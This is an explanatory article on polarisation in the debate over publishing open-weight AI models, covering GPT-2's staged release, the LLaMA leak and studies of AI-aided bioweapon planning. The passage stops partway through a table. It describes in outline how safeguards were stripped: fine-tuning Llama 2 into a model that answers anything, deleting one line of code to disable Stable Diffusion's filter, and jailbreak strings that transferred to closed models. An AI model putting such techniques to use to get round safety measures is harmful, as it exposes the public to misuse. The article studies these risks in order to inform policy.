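# Polarisation in the debate over open-source AI and its effect on policy

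## What an open model is and what the two sides disagree about

Open-source AI usually means an AI model whose developer has published its weights online for anyone to download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Since 2019, developers, researchers and governments have argued over whether the makers of powerful models should publish them. Advocates of open release say it spreads the benefits of the technology and keeps a few companies from controlling it. Advocates of restricted release say some models are, or soon will be, too dangerous to publish, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Public argument often makes both sides sound more extreme than they are. Advocates of restriction seldom want every model kept closed, and advocates of open release seldom deny that it carries risk.

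### What the weights let people do

The weights are the expensive part of a model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review guided by over 100 experts. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, so anyone who downloads them gets the result of the training without paying for it.

People who use a closed model send requests to computers that the developer or a partner runs. The developer can read the requests, refuse some of them, close an account, or change or retire the model. People who have a model's weights can run it without going through the developer. A hospital can run the model on its own machines, so patient records stay in the building. A small company can compress the model to run on cheaper hardware. Researchers can examine the numbers inside the model as it works, which they can't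 do through an ordinary paid service. Anyone with some skill can also fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on new data. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning too, but on their own machines and within limits they choose.

Fine-tuning can teach a model a minority language, but people also use it to remove safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) trace both the benefits and the risks of open models to the same properties: wider access, easier customisation, local use, no way to withdraw the model, and little ability to monitor how people use it.

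Release is permanent because people keep the copies they have downloaded. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers post models, can delete a file, which stops many casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can post it elsewhere or pass it along directly. The developer also cannot force a repair on those copies. A company that finds a flaw in its closed model fixes it for every user at once, while people running downloaded weights choose whether to update. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional". The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its own models' weights, so a safety group and a developer with good reason to defend release agree on this point. Because a developer can release a closed model later but cannot withdraw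 an open one, there is an argument for waiting when in doubt, although waiting also means forgoing the research and products that people would have built in the meantime.

### From closed service to full release

Between a secret model and a fully public one lie several steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* arranges them roughly as follows.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
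|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming access | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Programming access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model through the developer's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
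| Weights, data and code under a restrictive licence | Also study how the developer made it | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | All of this without restrictions on use | Olmo (Ai2) |

Releasing the weights is the biggest step for safety, because the developer no longer controls the machines the model runs on. Publishing the data and code as well lets outsiders learn much more, but it changes little about whether the developer can recall the model or monitor its use.

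Licences divide the lower rows further. In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers agreed on a non-binding vocabulary that reserves "open weights" for models under a true open-source licence and uses "weights available" for models whose licence limits their use (G7, 2026). Meta's Llama models, which have restrictive terms, would be "weights available". Most writers on safety call both kinds open-weight, with some justification, since a licence does little to stop someone determined to misuse a model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a licence that forbade it.

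### The quarrel over the words "open source"

In software, "open source" has had an agreed meaning since the late 1990s, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit. On 28 October 2024, the Initiative published a definition of open-source AI. Under this definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking permission. To make this possible, the developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

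Most objections to the Open Source Initiative's definition start with the fact that it lets developers describe some training data instead of sharing it. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires developers to share data that they may lawfully pass on, and to say where to find data that is public or for sale. For data that nobody may share, such as medical records, a full account of its origin and selection is enough. The Initiative argued in the same document that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The test is still demanding. In the Initiative's trial run, Olmo, Pythia and Google's T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed.

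At least 20 organisations, including Mozilla and the Eclipse Foundation, endorsed the text, but criticism was mounting (Cassel, 2024, *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition*). The security expert Bruce Schneier called it terrible, arguing in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024) that training data is the source code of a neural network, so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. Kühn, of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free software, complained in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* (2024) that the public could not reproduce a system built on undisclosed data, and that the Initiative should have issued recommendations until the field was older. Meta objected from the opposite side. Its spokesperson said there was "no single open source AI definition" (Axios, 2024, *Meta, OSI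 tussle over definition of open source AI*). The company wanted to keep using the term for Llama, and the Initiative had no legal means to prevent it.

The Initiative has answered arguments like Schneier's by saying that people who modify a trained model mostly work from the weights and the training code and do not go back to the original data. This is a fair reply about modifying a model but a weaker one about studying it, because the Initiative itself grants that the data matters for study. The G7 text, which the Initiative helped to draft, is stricter and excuses a developer from publishing data only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible.

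By September 2026, the Open Source Initiative's position was that open weights are good but open source is better (*Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better*, 2026). It wrote that open weights free users from a single supplier and let them adapt a model with their own data, but don't let anyone find out fully why a model gives the answers it gives. It used Olmo as an example of what more openness allows. Olmo's makers published the whole training set and snapshots from during training, so researchers could insert new facts into the data and observe when the model memorised or forgot them. The tone is friendlier to open weights than in the Initiative's general explainer, which reports that many regard them as a "lesser evil" than fully proprietary AI.

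The Open Source Initiative deliberately left safety out of its definition of open-source AI, calling it a separate conversation. Whether a model meets the definition therefore doesn't determine whether its release raises safety concerns. Llama 2, for example, fails the Initiative's test but has every property that worries advocates of restricted release.

### The case for open release

In July 2026 a group of technology companies and investors made the economic argument for open models to Washington in a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). A start-up or university that can download a capable model doesn't have to train its own or pay top prices for every small task. Many firms can compete to adapt and host the same model, which brings prices down. A customer that dislikes one supplier can move to another and keep the improvements it has made to the model.

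Control also matters for a less commercial reason. Hosted access lasts only as long as someone else permits it. Developers regularly retire old models, and scientists who published results with them can no longer repeat their experiments. Governments can also end access. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the US government pulled Anthropic's closed model Fable 5 in June 2026. No one can withdraw a model in this way once a laboratory has the file on its own server.

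Researchers need weights for much of the work that safety depends on, including the study of what happens inside a model. For some projects they also need models without a company's filters. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of simulations of human behaviour that have to include toxic speech. In computer security, defenders can run an open model inside their own network, which keeps confidential data there, and the signatories of the July letter argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* suggests that closing off one provider may only determine who gets a capability easily and who has to look elsewhere, without controlling the capability itself.

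There is also a political argument for openness. When a handful of companies run the models that everyone uses, they decide what those models will discuss, which languages they work well in, and who may build on them. An essay from the AI Now Institute presents openness as a way to challenge that concentration of power, but warns that it is not a cure, because computing power and data remain scarce and expensive. Kapoor and colleagues similarly caution that open models may increase competition among applications while leaving the market for chips as concentrated as before.

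### The case for restricting some releases

The developer of a closed model has several chances to stop misuse. The model may refuse a harmful request. If it does not, monitoring may detect the pattern, and the company can then close the account and fix the weakness. A developer that publishes the model loses all of these chances. Someone who wants help with an attack can privately retrain the model not to refuse, then share the altered copy with many people who lack the skill to make it themselves. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident, because fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes erodes them.

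Advocates of restriction argue that this matters because of the harm the most capable models could do. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, sees the gravest problem in biology. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on its position, Amodei worried that a model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years. If so, attackers would have an advantage even if defenders had the same model. Amodei added that testing before release should settle such questions case by case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by researchers from many institutions, describes the management of open-weight misuse as "a shared international interest".

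Some points also count against the view that open models are more dangerous. Closed models leak harmful answers too, and thieves could steal their weights, though no case had been publicly confirmed by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Tse and colleagues judge that the danger from the largest open models lies mainly with well-resourced attackers, because these models need so much computing power. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so a misuser has less to recover. This has worked better than safeguards added afterwards, but researchers cannot yet say how well any of these methods hold up against a serious attacker.

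The two sides mostly agree on the facts. The signatories of the July letter write that released weights "are beyond the original developer's control", and advocates of restriction accept most of the listed benefits. They disagree about how much harm a release adds to what existing models, tools and information already make possible, which researchers call its marginal risk, and about who has to prove it. The signatories ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on "demonstrated safety". Because there is little evidence either way, the side that has to prove its case tends to lose, and this does more to explain why the argument is so heated than any single finding.

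### When disagreement becomes polarisation

People can disagree about all of that in good faith for a long time. In a polarised debate, they sort into camps, treat the choice as all or nothing and stop answering each other. Four signs help to distinguish polarisation from good-faith disagreement.

One sign of polarisation is that a false claim about a bill or paper keeps circulating after someone has pointed to the text, and nobody on the claimant's side corrects it. A misreading alone is not a sign, since everyone sometimes misreads a long bill or a technical paper.

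Another habit is to attack the opponent's motives instead of answering the argument. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei had to reject accusations that Anthropic wanted to shield its closed-model business from competition. Anthropic does sell closed models, and readers may fairly keep that in mind, but it has no bearing on whether defences against a virus take longer to build than the virus. People also question motives within their own camp. Schneier wrote that industry seemed to have co-opted the Open Source Initiative, and in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* the Initiative accused a couple of its critics of helping Meta to misuse the term "open source".

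The third sign is an all-or-nothing framing. The July letter responds to the risks of open weights by arguing against a prohibition. Anthropic says it never sought one and asks for safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The letter does not mention this middle position. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Calibrating Openness in AI* (2025) rejects the framing, arguing that policy has to deal with particular kinds of openness rather than openness in the abstract.

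The last sign is that people read evidence according to their camp, so a person's side predicts their verdict on a study better than the study's design does. Some disagreements over evidence are more innocent, because two honest readers could draw opposite conclusions from incomplete work. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven analyses of misuse and found six of them incomplete as assessments of marginal risk, partly because each had covered different steps of the problem under different assumptions.

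### How policy can suffer

Delay is the most obvious damage polarisation does, and the easiest to misdiagnose. Policymakers who regulate a new technology before the evidence is in may write useless rules, and those who wait may let serious harm happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". A pause to gather facts is therefore not a failure in itself, but it becomes one when the facts would support a decision and the dispute prevents it.

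Lawmakers may also write rules that treat every open-weight model alike. Özcan and colleagues looked at the ten most downloaded open-weight text models on Hugging Face in 2025 and found that some were about 400 times larger than others. A ban or an exemption for the whole group would be wrong for some of the models.

Poorly drawn definitions cause harm that is less obvious. If a law eases safety duties for "open source" models, whether a model qualifies may depend on a licence clause or a description of its training data, neither of which affects whether someone can remove its safeguards to misuse it. If the law says only "open", companies will argue over who qualifies, as Meta and the Open Source Initiative already do.

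Finally, governments can ask for expert advice and then not act on it. Experts tend to recommend graded measures, such as tests for the most capable models or release in stages. Few people may defend these measures while each camp is focused on preventing the other's extreme.

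## From GPT-2 to Llama 2: how the camps formed, 2019 to 2023

The first prominent dispute over publishing a language model ended in a compromise that other laboratories copied. In February 2019 OpenAI, then a small company in San Francisco, held back most of its model GPT-2 and released the rest in steps over the next nine months. People disagreed about whether that was sensible for this one model, but by the end of 2023 many of them were arguing about whether AI in general should be open or closed.

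### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. The model could write a page of fairly coherent prose, though this often took a few tries and the text sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI worried in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It published a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data.

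OpenAI presented the decision as an experiment. It wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today" and acknowledged that other researchers could build the same thing. It wanted to give researchers time to agree on how to publish risky work before stronger models arrived. Dario Amodei, now of Anthropic, co-wrote the announcement.

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted a procedure it called staged release. It would publish successively larger versions of GPT-2 and study the effects between releases, while a few outside partners examined the largest versions privately. Before each release it considered how easily people of different skill levels could get coherent text from the model, how soon others would replicate it, and whether anyone was misusing the versions already published.

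Some researchers thought OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The critics quoted by name mostly argued about the release itself rather than OpenAI's motives. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who had built an open copy of GPT-2, thought withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best tools for detecting their own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, saw little use in staging the release of a model that others could replicate so easily, but thought it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intent but questioned "all the fanfare". His institute had also used a staged release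 for a similar model, Grover.

In 2019, people hadn't yet split into camps. Hugging Face chose not to release its large GPT-2 model, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. That summer, Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote a working paper on release practices for research that people might misuse. Of the four signs of polarisation, only attacks on motives appeared that year, and the people making them had other arguments too.

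OpenAI's partners meanwhile studied what people could do with the model. Researchers at Cornell University showed readers articles that GPT-2 had written and a person had picked out, much as a propagandist would. In one group, 72% of readers found these articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, published in August, reported that such results made the company more cautious about releasing language models.

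OpenAI still published the full model in November. *GPT-2 1.5B release* explains why. Readers had rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the text of the half-size model, which was already public, 6.72, so releasing the full model would add little. Advocates of open release now rely on this kind of argument about marginal risk. There was also some evidence of danger, as researchers at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on detection alone. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

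That finding did not settle whether the alarm was false or GPT-2 was too clumsy to be useful to spammers. OpenAI expected more misuse once such text became more reliable, and conceded that it could not see every threat. It was also unclear whether withholding the weights had prevented any misuse, because by August the company had already spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model.

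### The LLaMA leak

By early 2023 several leading laboratories had stopped publishing the weights of their best models. OpenAI offered GPT-4 only through its own service, and DeepMind kept its model Chinchilla entirely private. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) attributes this retreat to competition as well as worries about misuse. OpenAI had no language model to sell in 2019, but by 2023 it did, so keeping weights private also protected its revenue. When it argued for doing so on safety grounds, opponents could point to its commercial interest instead of answering the argument.

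In February 2023, Meta let approved researchers download the weights of its new model, LLaMA, but did not publish them. Within days someone had posted the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it. Seger and colleagues think such leaks are likely to be frequent, because even a large model's weights fit in a file that people can copy easily and without trace. If they are right, giving outsiders a copy under agreed terms is a weaker compromise than it looks, and a laboratory that wants to help researchers without publishing the weights has to keep the model on its own machines.

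With the leak, the debate also shifted from a particular model to whether AI should be open or closed. On 8 March Guzman (2023), in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate*, described a debate between researchers who wanted outsiders to scrutinise AI systems and critics who championed closed research. The article opened with a faked recording of Taylor Swift's voice. LLaMA writes text and nothing in the article connects it with the recording, but the example seemed to fit a debate about openness in general. That framing left out whether this particular model had made anything worse in the hands of the people who now had it. The newsletter may only have simplified the debate, but the months that followed suggest that the participants had come to see it in much the same way.

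### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA. The two senators led the US Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law.

The senators' evidence of harm was thin. LLaMA had complied with a request to write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and begs for money, while OpenAI's ChatGPT had refused. People had used LLaMA to automate conversations on Tinder. Stanford researchers had built a chatbot on LLaMA but soon took it down because it gave false and troubling answers. None of this shows much added harm, since a fraudster can write a begging letter without help, and the senators noted that criminals had used ChatGPT for malware and phishing. Their complaint about procedure was stronger,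 because Meta could have foreseen that the weights would spread, yet it appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the consequences, and its documentation was sparse compared with what OpenAI had published about GPT-4.

The senators acknowledged the benefits of openness at length, including research that closed systems make difficult and competition with a few dominant firms, and they did not ask Meta to stop releasing models. Several of their nine questions concerned options between full release and none. They asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through its own servers, when it thought full access was necessary, and whether it had a policy for withholding models above some level of capability or size. They also questioned Meta's motives, writing that it had "purported" to release LLaMA for research on abuse and recalling that its chief AI scientist had called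 open models key to its commercial success.

Many readers took the letter as an attack on open-source AI as a whole. Experts quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak* considered it a threat to the open-source community. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, spoke of the "politics of intimidation" and thought that officials and the sellers of closed models both found open source an easy target. The critics had some reason for suspicion, because three weeks earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the same subcommittee that he agreed with calls for a new agency to regulate AI. But suspicion of OpenAI did not settle whether Meta had assessed the risks of its own model. The dispute showed polarisation in that each side questioned the other's motives, and the letter's critics treated questions of degree as a choice between open source and its suppression.

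Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* describes the company as doubling down. On 18 July Meta released Llama 2, this time without vetting researchers first, and let businesses use it for free.

Meta called Llama 2 open source, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users could not use the model under the standard licence terms, and nobody could use its output to train other language models. *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (Robison, 2023) described these conditions as a way to freeze out competitors. Press coverage also contrasted Meta with its rival OpenAI. The headline of *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023) said that OpenAI had once published its models too, before deciding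 that this was "just not wise".

Seger and colleagues explain why openness can be profitable. Outside developers improve the model for free, the company can use their improvements in its own products, and it can hire people who already know its tools. So both camps now included a large company whose stated principle suited its business, although Meta later became less committed to openness. This made the accusations about motives easy to support, but they did not help anyone decide whether a given model was safe to publish.

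### The protest at Meta's office

Until then, the loudest demands for a general rule had come from advocates of open release. On 29 September 2023, a small group of advocates of restriction protested outside Meta's office in San Francisco to demand a general rule of their own. The organiser, Holly Elmore, had called for the protest ten days earlier. In *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* (Elmore, 2023), posted on an effective altruism forum, she called Meta's models "fundamentally unsafe" because anyone could remove their safety measures. She wanted Meta to stop the "irreversible proliferation" of weights before it released more dangerous ones.

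The claim about safeguards was sound, but the claim that the models were unsafe was much harder to defend, and sympathetic readers objected to it at once. In the discussion under Elmore's call, one of them argued that current models were far less dangerous than the ones safety researchers feared, and that the protest should be about Meta's policy for future models. This reader worried that in five or ten years opponents would cite a record of false alarms against every serious proposal. Elmore answered that the models were already unsafe because of what people could do with them, and would become more so. Other sympathisers thought the public would miss the distinction anyway, and that movements seldom succeed by being careful.

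Elmore also accused Meta of trading on the goodwill of open source, because Llama's licence did not meet the Open Source Initiative's standard. Readers pointed out that the protest was asking Meta to become less open, and she removed the accusation as too confusing. This small episode shows people correcting their own side in public, which happens less often once a dispute is fully polarised.

The press notice, reproduced in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), went further than the call. Its headline said that "sharing model weights is fundamentally unsafe", which, taken literally, includes GPT-2 and every harmless model on Hugging Face. Yet the same notice called for "responsible release", which leaves room for publishing some models. People who saw only the headline would reasonably conclude that the protesters wanted no weights published. An IEEE Spectrum report, which beSpacific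 reposted as *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*, described open-source AI as a "lightning rod" and contrasted the protesters with people who held that openness was the only way to ensure trust in AI, so the issue was now being framed as all or nothing on both sides.

### The quarrel around Bletchley

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in early November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the summit to gather signatures for a short statement in favour of openness. More than 1,800 people eventually signed.

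Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* concedes that malicious people can abuse open models, but adds that they can abuse proprietary ones too. The signatories wanted independent research, more public scrutiny and easier entry for new companies, though they acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should release open models. They included Yann LeCun of Meta and a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, but also Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, researchers best known for exposing harms that commercial AI systems had already caused. Commercial interest alone cannot explain such a broad alliance, and many of its members feared concentrated power more than misuse.

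The statement is less careful about the opposing view. Its signatories called the idea that tight proprietary control is the only way to protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst", but they named nobody who held it. Seger and colleagues, who made the most detailed case for restriction that autumn, explicitly denied it. The final line, "openness is an antidote, not a poison", works well as a slogan but offers little help in judging any particular release.

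A week later, Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023) complained that coverage of the summit had offered a "binary choice" between optimism and existential fear. It warned that some people were using that fear to propose measures that would shut down open-source AI. Mozilla preferred to explore "responsible release", the same phrase the protesters outside Meta had used. The two groups would certainly have disagreed about where to draw the line, but each claimed the middle position and described the other as extreme.

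On social media the dispute was more personal. Shortly before the summit, LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would hand them control of the industry. The investors Marc Andreessen and Vinod Khosla had a similar argument in March 2024. Andreessen, whose firm had invested in developers of open models, accused Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, of lobbying to ban open source. Khosla replied by asking whether Andreessen would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project. In making that comparison, Khosla assumed that the models are as dangerous as an atomic bomb, which is the point in dispute.

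### What Seger and colleagues proposed, and how a critic described it

More than twenty people contributed to the work by Seger and colleagues, including Ovadya, who had also contributed to the 2019 working paper. Most of the work came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Britain. Seger and colleagues expected that models would soon match or beat people at a broad range of mental tasks. They asked whether developers should publish those that could cause severe physical harm or disrupt essential services, and concluded that for some of them the risks might outweigh the benefits.

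Much of the case rests on a comparison with ordinary software. Publishing a program's code tends to help defenders more than attackers, but Seger and colleagues doubt that this carries over to powerful AI models. When outsiders find a flaw in an open program, its maintainers can usually write a patch, and most users want to install it. Understanding an AI model's flaws takes researchers much time and money, and there is often no simple fix. Attackers who hold the weights can study them for weaknesses, and they have every reason to ignore an update. Some safeguards are also easy to remove. For example, anyone could switch off the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code.

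One example from Seger and colleagues supports both sides. Researchers used the weights of Llama 2 and another open model to compute strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. The same strings also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Seger and colleagues cite this as a danger, because open models had exposed weaknesses in closed ones. An advocate of open release could answer that the weaknesses already existed and that outsiders found them because they had access to weights. Mozilla's statement makes this general argument about scrutiny, but does not address how hard it is to fix the weaknesses that scrutiny finds.

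The paper also addressed the claim that open release democratises AI. It distinguished four possible meanings: more people building AI, more people using it, profits shared more widely, and a public say in how AI is governed. Publishing weights does most for the first and least for the last, because the public has no more say in a company's decision to publish than in a decision to withhold. This is a serious answer to the political argument for openness, but it does not rebut the point that a company can withdraw a service but not a published file.

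They made five recommendations:

- Developers and governments should accept that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish, at least at first.
- Developers should assess the risks before publishing, including what people could do with a model after fine-tuning it.
- They should consider alternatives, such as staged release or special access for researchers and auditors.
- Standards bodies and open-source communities should work out together which parts of a model developers can safely release, and when.
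- Governments should oversee open models and enforce safety measures where the stakes are high enough.

Seger and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they were not claiming existing models were too risky. They called the choice between fully open and fully closed a "false dichotomy" and described open-sourcing as valuable in most cases. They also warned that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors. The people they thanked for comments included Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a group that publishes open models, who later signed Mozilla's statement. Her comments show that the camps were still talking to each other, though not that she agreed with the paper.

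*Propaganda or Science* (2023), by a blogger who writes as 1a3orn, introduces the work as a policy paper "arguing that we should ban powerful open source LLMs" (large language models). This description leaves out the words "some" and "at least initially", and it turns a call for risk assessment into a demand for a ban. 1a3orn's main target was the evidence on biological weapons, and one of the co-authors replied that some of that criticism was valid. But the post also accused the field of propaganda and blamed its main funder, the foundation Open Philanthropy, for funding research that would always reach the same conclusion. A commenter at another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy replied that they could recall only one project that the foundation had asked their organisation to take on. The commenter added that the foundation had also funded the institute of a researcher whose doubts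 about the danger 1a3orn had cited with approval.

Readers quoted the footnote back at 1a3orn, who conceded in the comments on *Propaganda or Science* that the difference between current and future models had deserved more attention. The opening line still refers to a ban. This is a partial failure by the test of whether anyone on the claimant's side corrects a misreading, because 1a3orn made the concession only in the comments, where few later readers would look.

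1a3orn also had a fair reply. Seger and colleagues argued that governments should prepare measures now because of dangers that might be some way off, but they were not quite consistent about how soon those dangers might arrive. The footnote disclaimed any prediction about the next generation of models, but elsewhere they called it "prudent to assume" that the next generation could be capable enough to make specific extreme risks real. They also listed licences and fines among the ways to enforce a decision, and suggested that regulation might specify when developers may publish. Anyone who expected regulators to be strict could foresee a ban, even though they had not asked for one.

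The authors did not specify a level of capability above which a developer should withhold a model, or a procedure for releasing it once society was better prepared. Another participant in the discussion thought this uncertainty was a large part of what worried advocates of open weights. 1a3orn would have worried less about limits that rose over time, but expected regulators to tighten them instead, and knew of groups that wanted them to do so.

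## The dispute over biological weapons evidence

In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn complained that most of the evidence about open models and biological weapons traced back to a single experiment, which had no control group attempting the same task without an AI model. Critics made the same objection to another experiment from the autumn of 2023, which directly tested what happens when a developer publishes a model's weights. Later researchers included control groups, so this dispute, unlike most of the quarrels of 2023, gained new evidence relevant to the objection.

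### A hackathon without a control group

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, describe a hackathon they held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The 17 participants ranged from complete novices to graduate students in synthetic biology. Each played a terrorist who wanted the 1918 influenza virus, which the researchers chose because most people now have some immunity to its descendants. The participants questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2 side by side and could also search the web. One version still had Meta's safeguards, while the other, nicknamed "Spicy", had further training that made it answer anything.

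Gopal and colleagues had the participants state openly that they intended to kill people, because they wanted to learn about future models, whose safeguards might be nearly perfect. Llama 2's safeguards were far from perfect, but they could usually detect users who declared themselves terrorists, so for such requests Llama 2 could stand in for a much safer model.

Eleven of the 17 kept closely to these instructions. The original model refused them almost every time, and the altered one nearly always tried to help. Nobody collected all the necessary information in the one to three hours available, though one person came very close. When the researchers questioned the altered model themselves, they could get every item on their checklist, but only by recognising and ignoring its mistakes. Making the altered version had cost about $200, while training a model like Llama 2 from scratch would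 have cost millions.

The experiment shows convincingly that people can strip the safeguards from a published model at very little cost. It doesn't show how much the stripped model helped, because every participant used both versions and none worked with the internet alone. Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that the information was online anyway. They replied that a model spares a layperson the work of finding and simplifying it, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks easy. Both claims are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them.

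People who shared the researchers' worry also wanted a control group. The blog post *Public Weights?* asked for a follow-up study with one and guessed that people without a model would do quite a bit worse, but a prediction market put the chance of that at 17%. In an online discussion, one of the study's co-authors accepted that the paper did not show that current open models significantly raised the risk from non-experts, but stood by its main claim about future models.

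In the comments on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, one reader was more interested in motives and thought the accusation against Open Philanthropy, which had also funded the hackathon study, mattered most. Another pointed out that RAND, an American research institute, was already writing up an experiment that compared teams with and without AI models.

### RAND and OpenAI add the comparison

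The RAND results appeared in January 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 12 teams of three researchers to plan a biological attack in one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while two others could also use one of two AI models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

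Experts rated each plan from 1 to 9, once for its biology and once for its practical side. Mouton and colleagues combined the two ratings with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan with a 9 and a 1 scored 3, where an ordinary average would have given it 5. The lower score makes sense because an attack fails if either half of the plan is hopeless.

Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52 and teams with a model averaged 3.30. If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan reached the range the experts considered satisfactory.

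Mouton and colleagues added three teams with unusual backgrounds. Two of them knew little about biology or AI, and their plans came last and third from last even though they had a model. The highest score, 5.24, went to a team skilled at getting round safeguards, but mostly because its members read scientific papers diligently. Fewer experts marked this team's plan, and they skipped a round of discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point, so the lead may not be real. A team's membership seemed to matter more than its access to a model. There were only four internet-only teams, so differences in membership could easily have hidden a moderate effect of the models.

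Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND had overstated the result by announcing that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, when the teams had only written plans. The study also has a weakness as evidence about open weights, because one of its two models refused many detailed questions, which sent its users back to Google. Someone with the weights could have removed those refusals first. Mouton and colleagues therefore did not compare a model without safeguards with their control group. Gopal and colleagues had tested such a model, but without a control group.

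OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, much like an open model after someone has removed its safeguards. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, average scores were higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points for biologists and 0.25 for students. Neither difference was statistically significant, but OpenAI acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects. Participants also found dangerous information online more easily than OpenAI had expected, which leaves less for a model to add.

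People interpreted these results differently. Kapoor and colleagues cited both studies as finding that language models do not significantly increase access to the information an attacker needs. OpenAI took its own results to mean that GPT-4 may help experts find such information. Both statements fit the data, since a small study can miss a real effect. For the same reason, the lack of a significant result in either study does not show that the models have no effect.

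### Marginal risk, step by step

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues set out what a complete study of misuse must cover. They adapted a method from computer security, where specialists describe an attacker and the existing defences before judging a new danger. The table shows their six steps applied to a novice who wants to obtain a dangerous virus, along with their verdict on the hackathon study.

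| Step | What an assessor would ask about this threat | Verdict on Gopal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who is the attacker, and what skills and money do they have? | Clear |
| Existing risk | How likely is such an attack without open models? | Missing |
| Existing defences | How well do immunity and controls on materials and equipment already work? | Partial |
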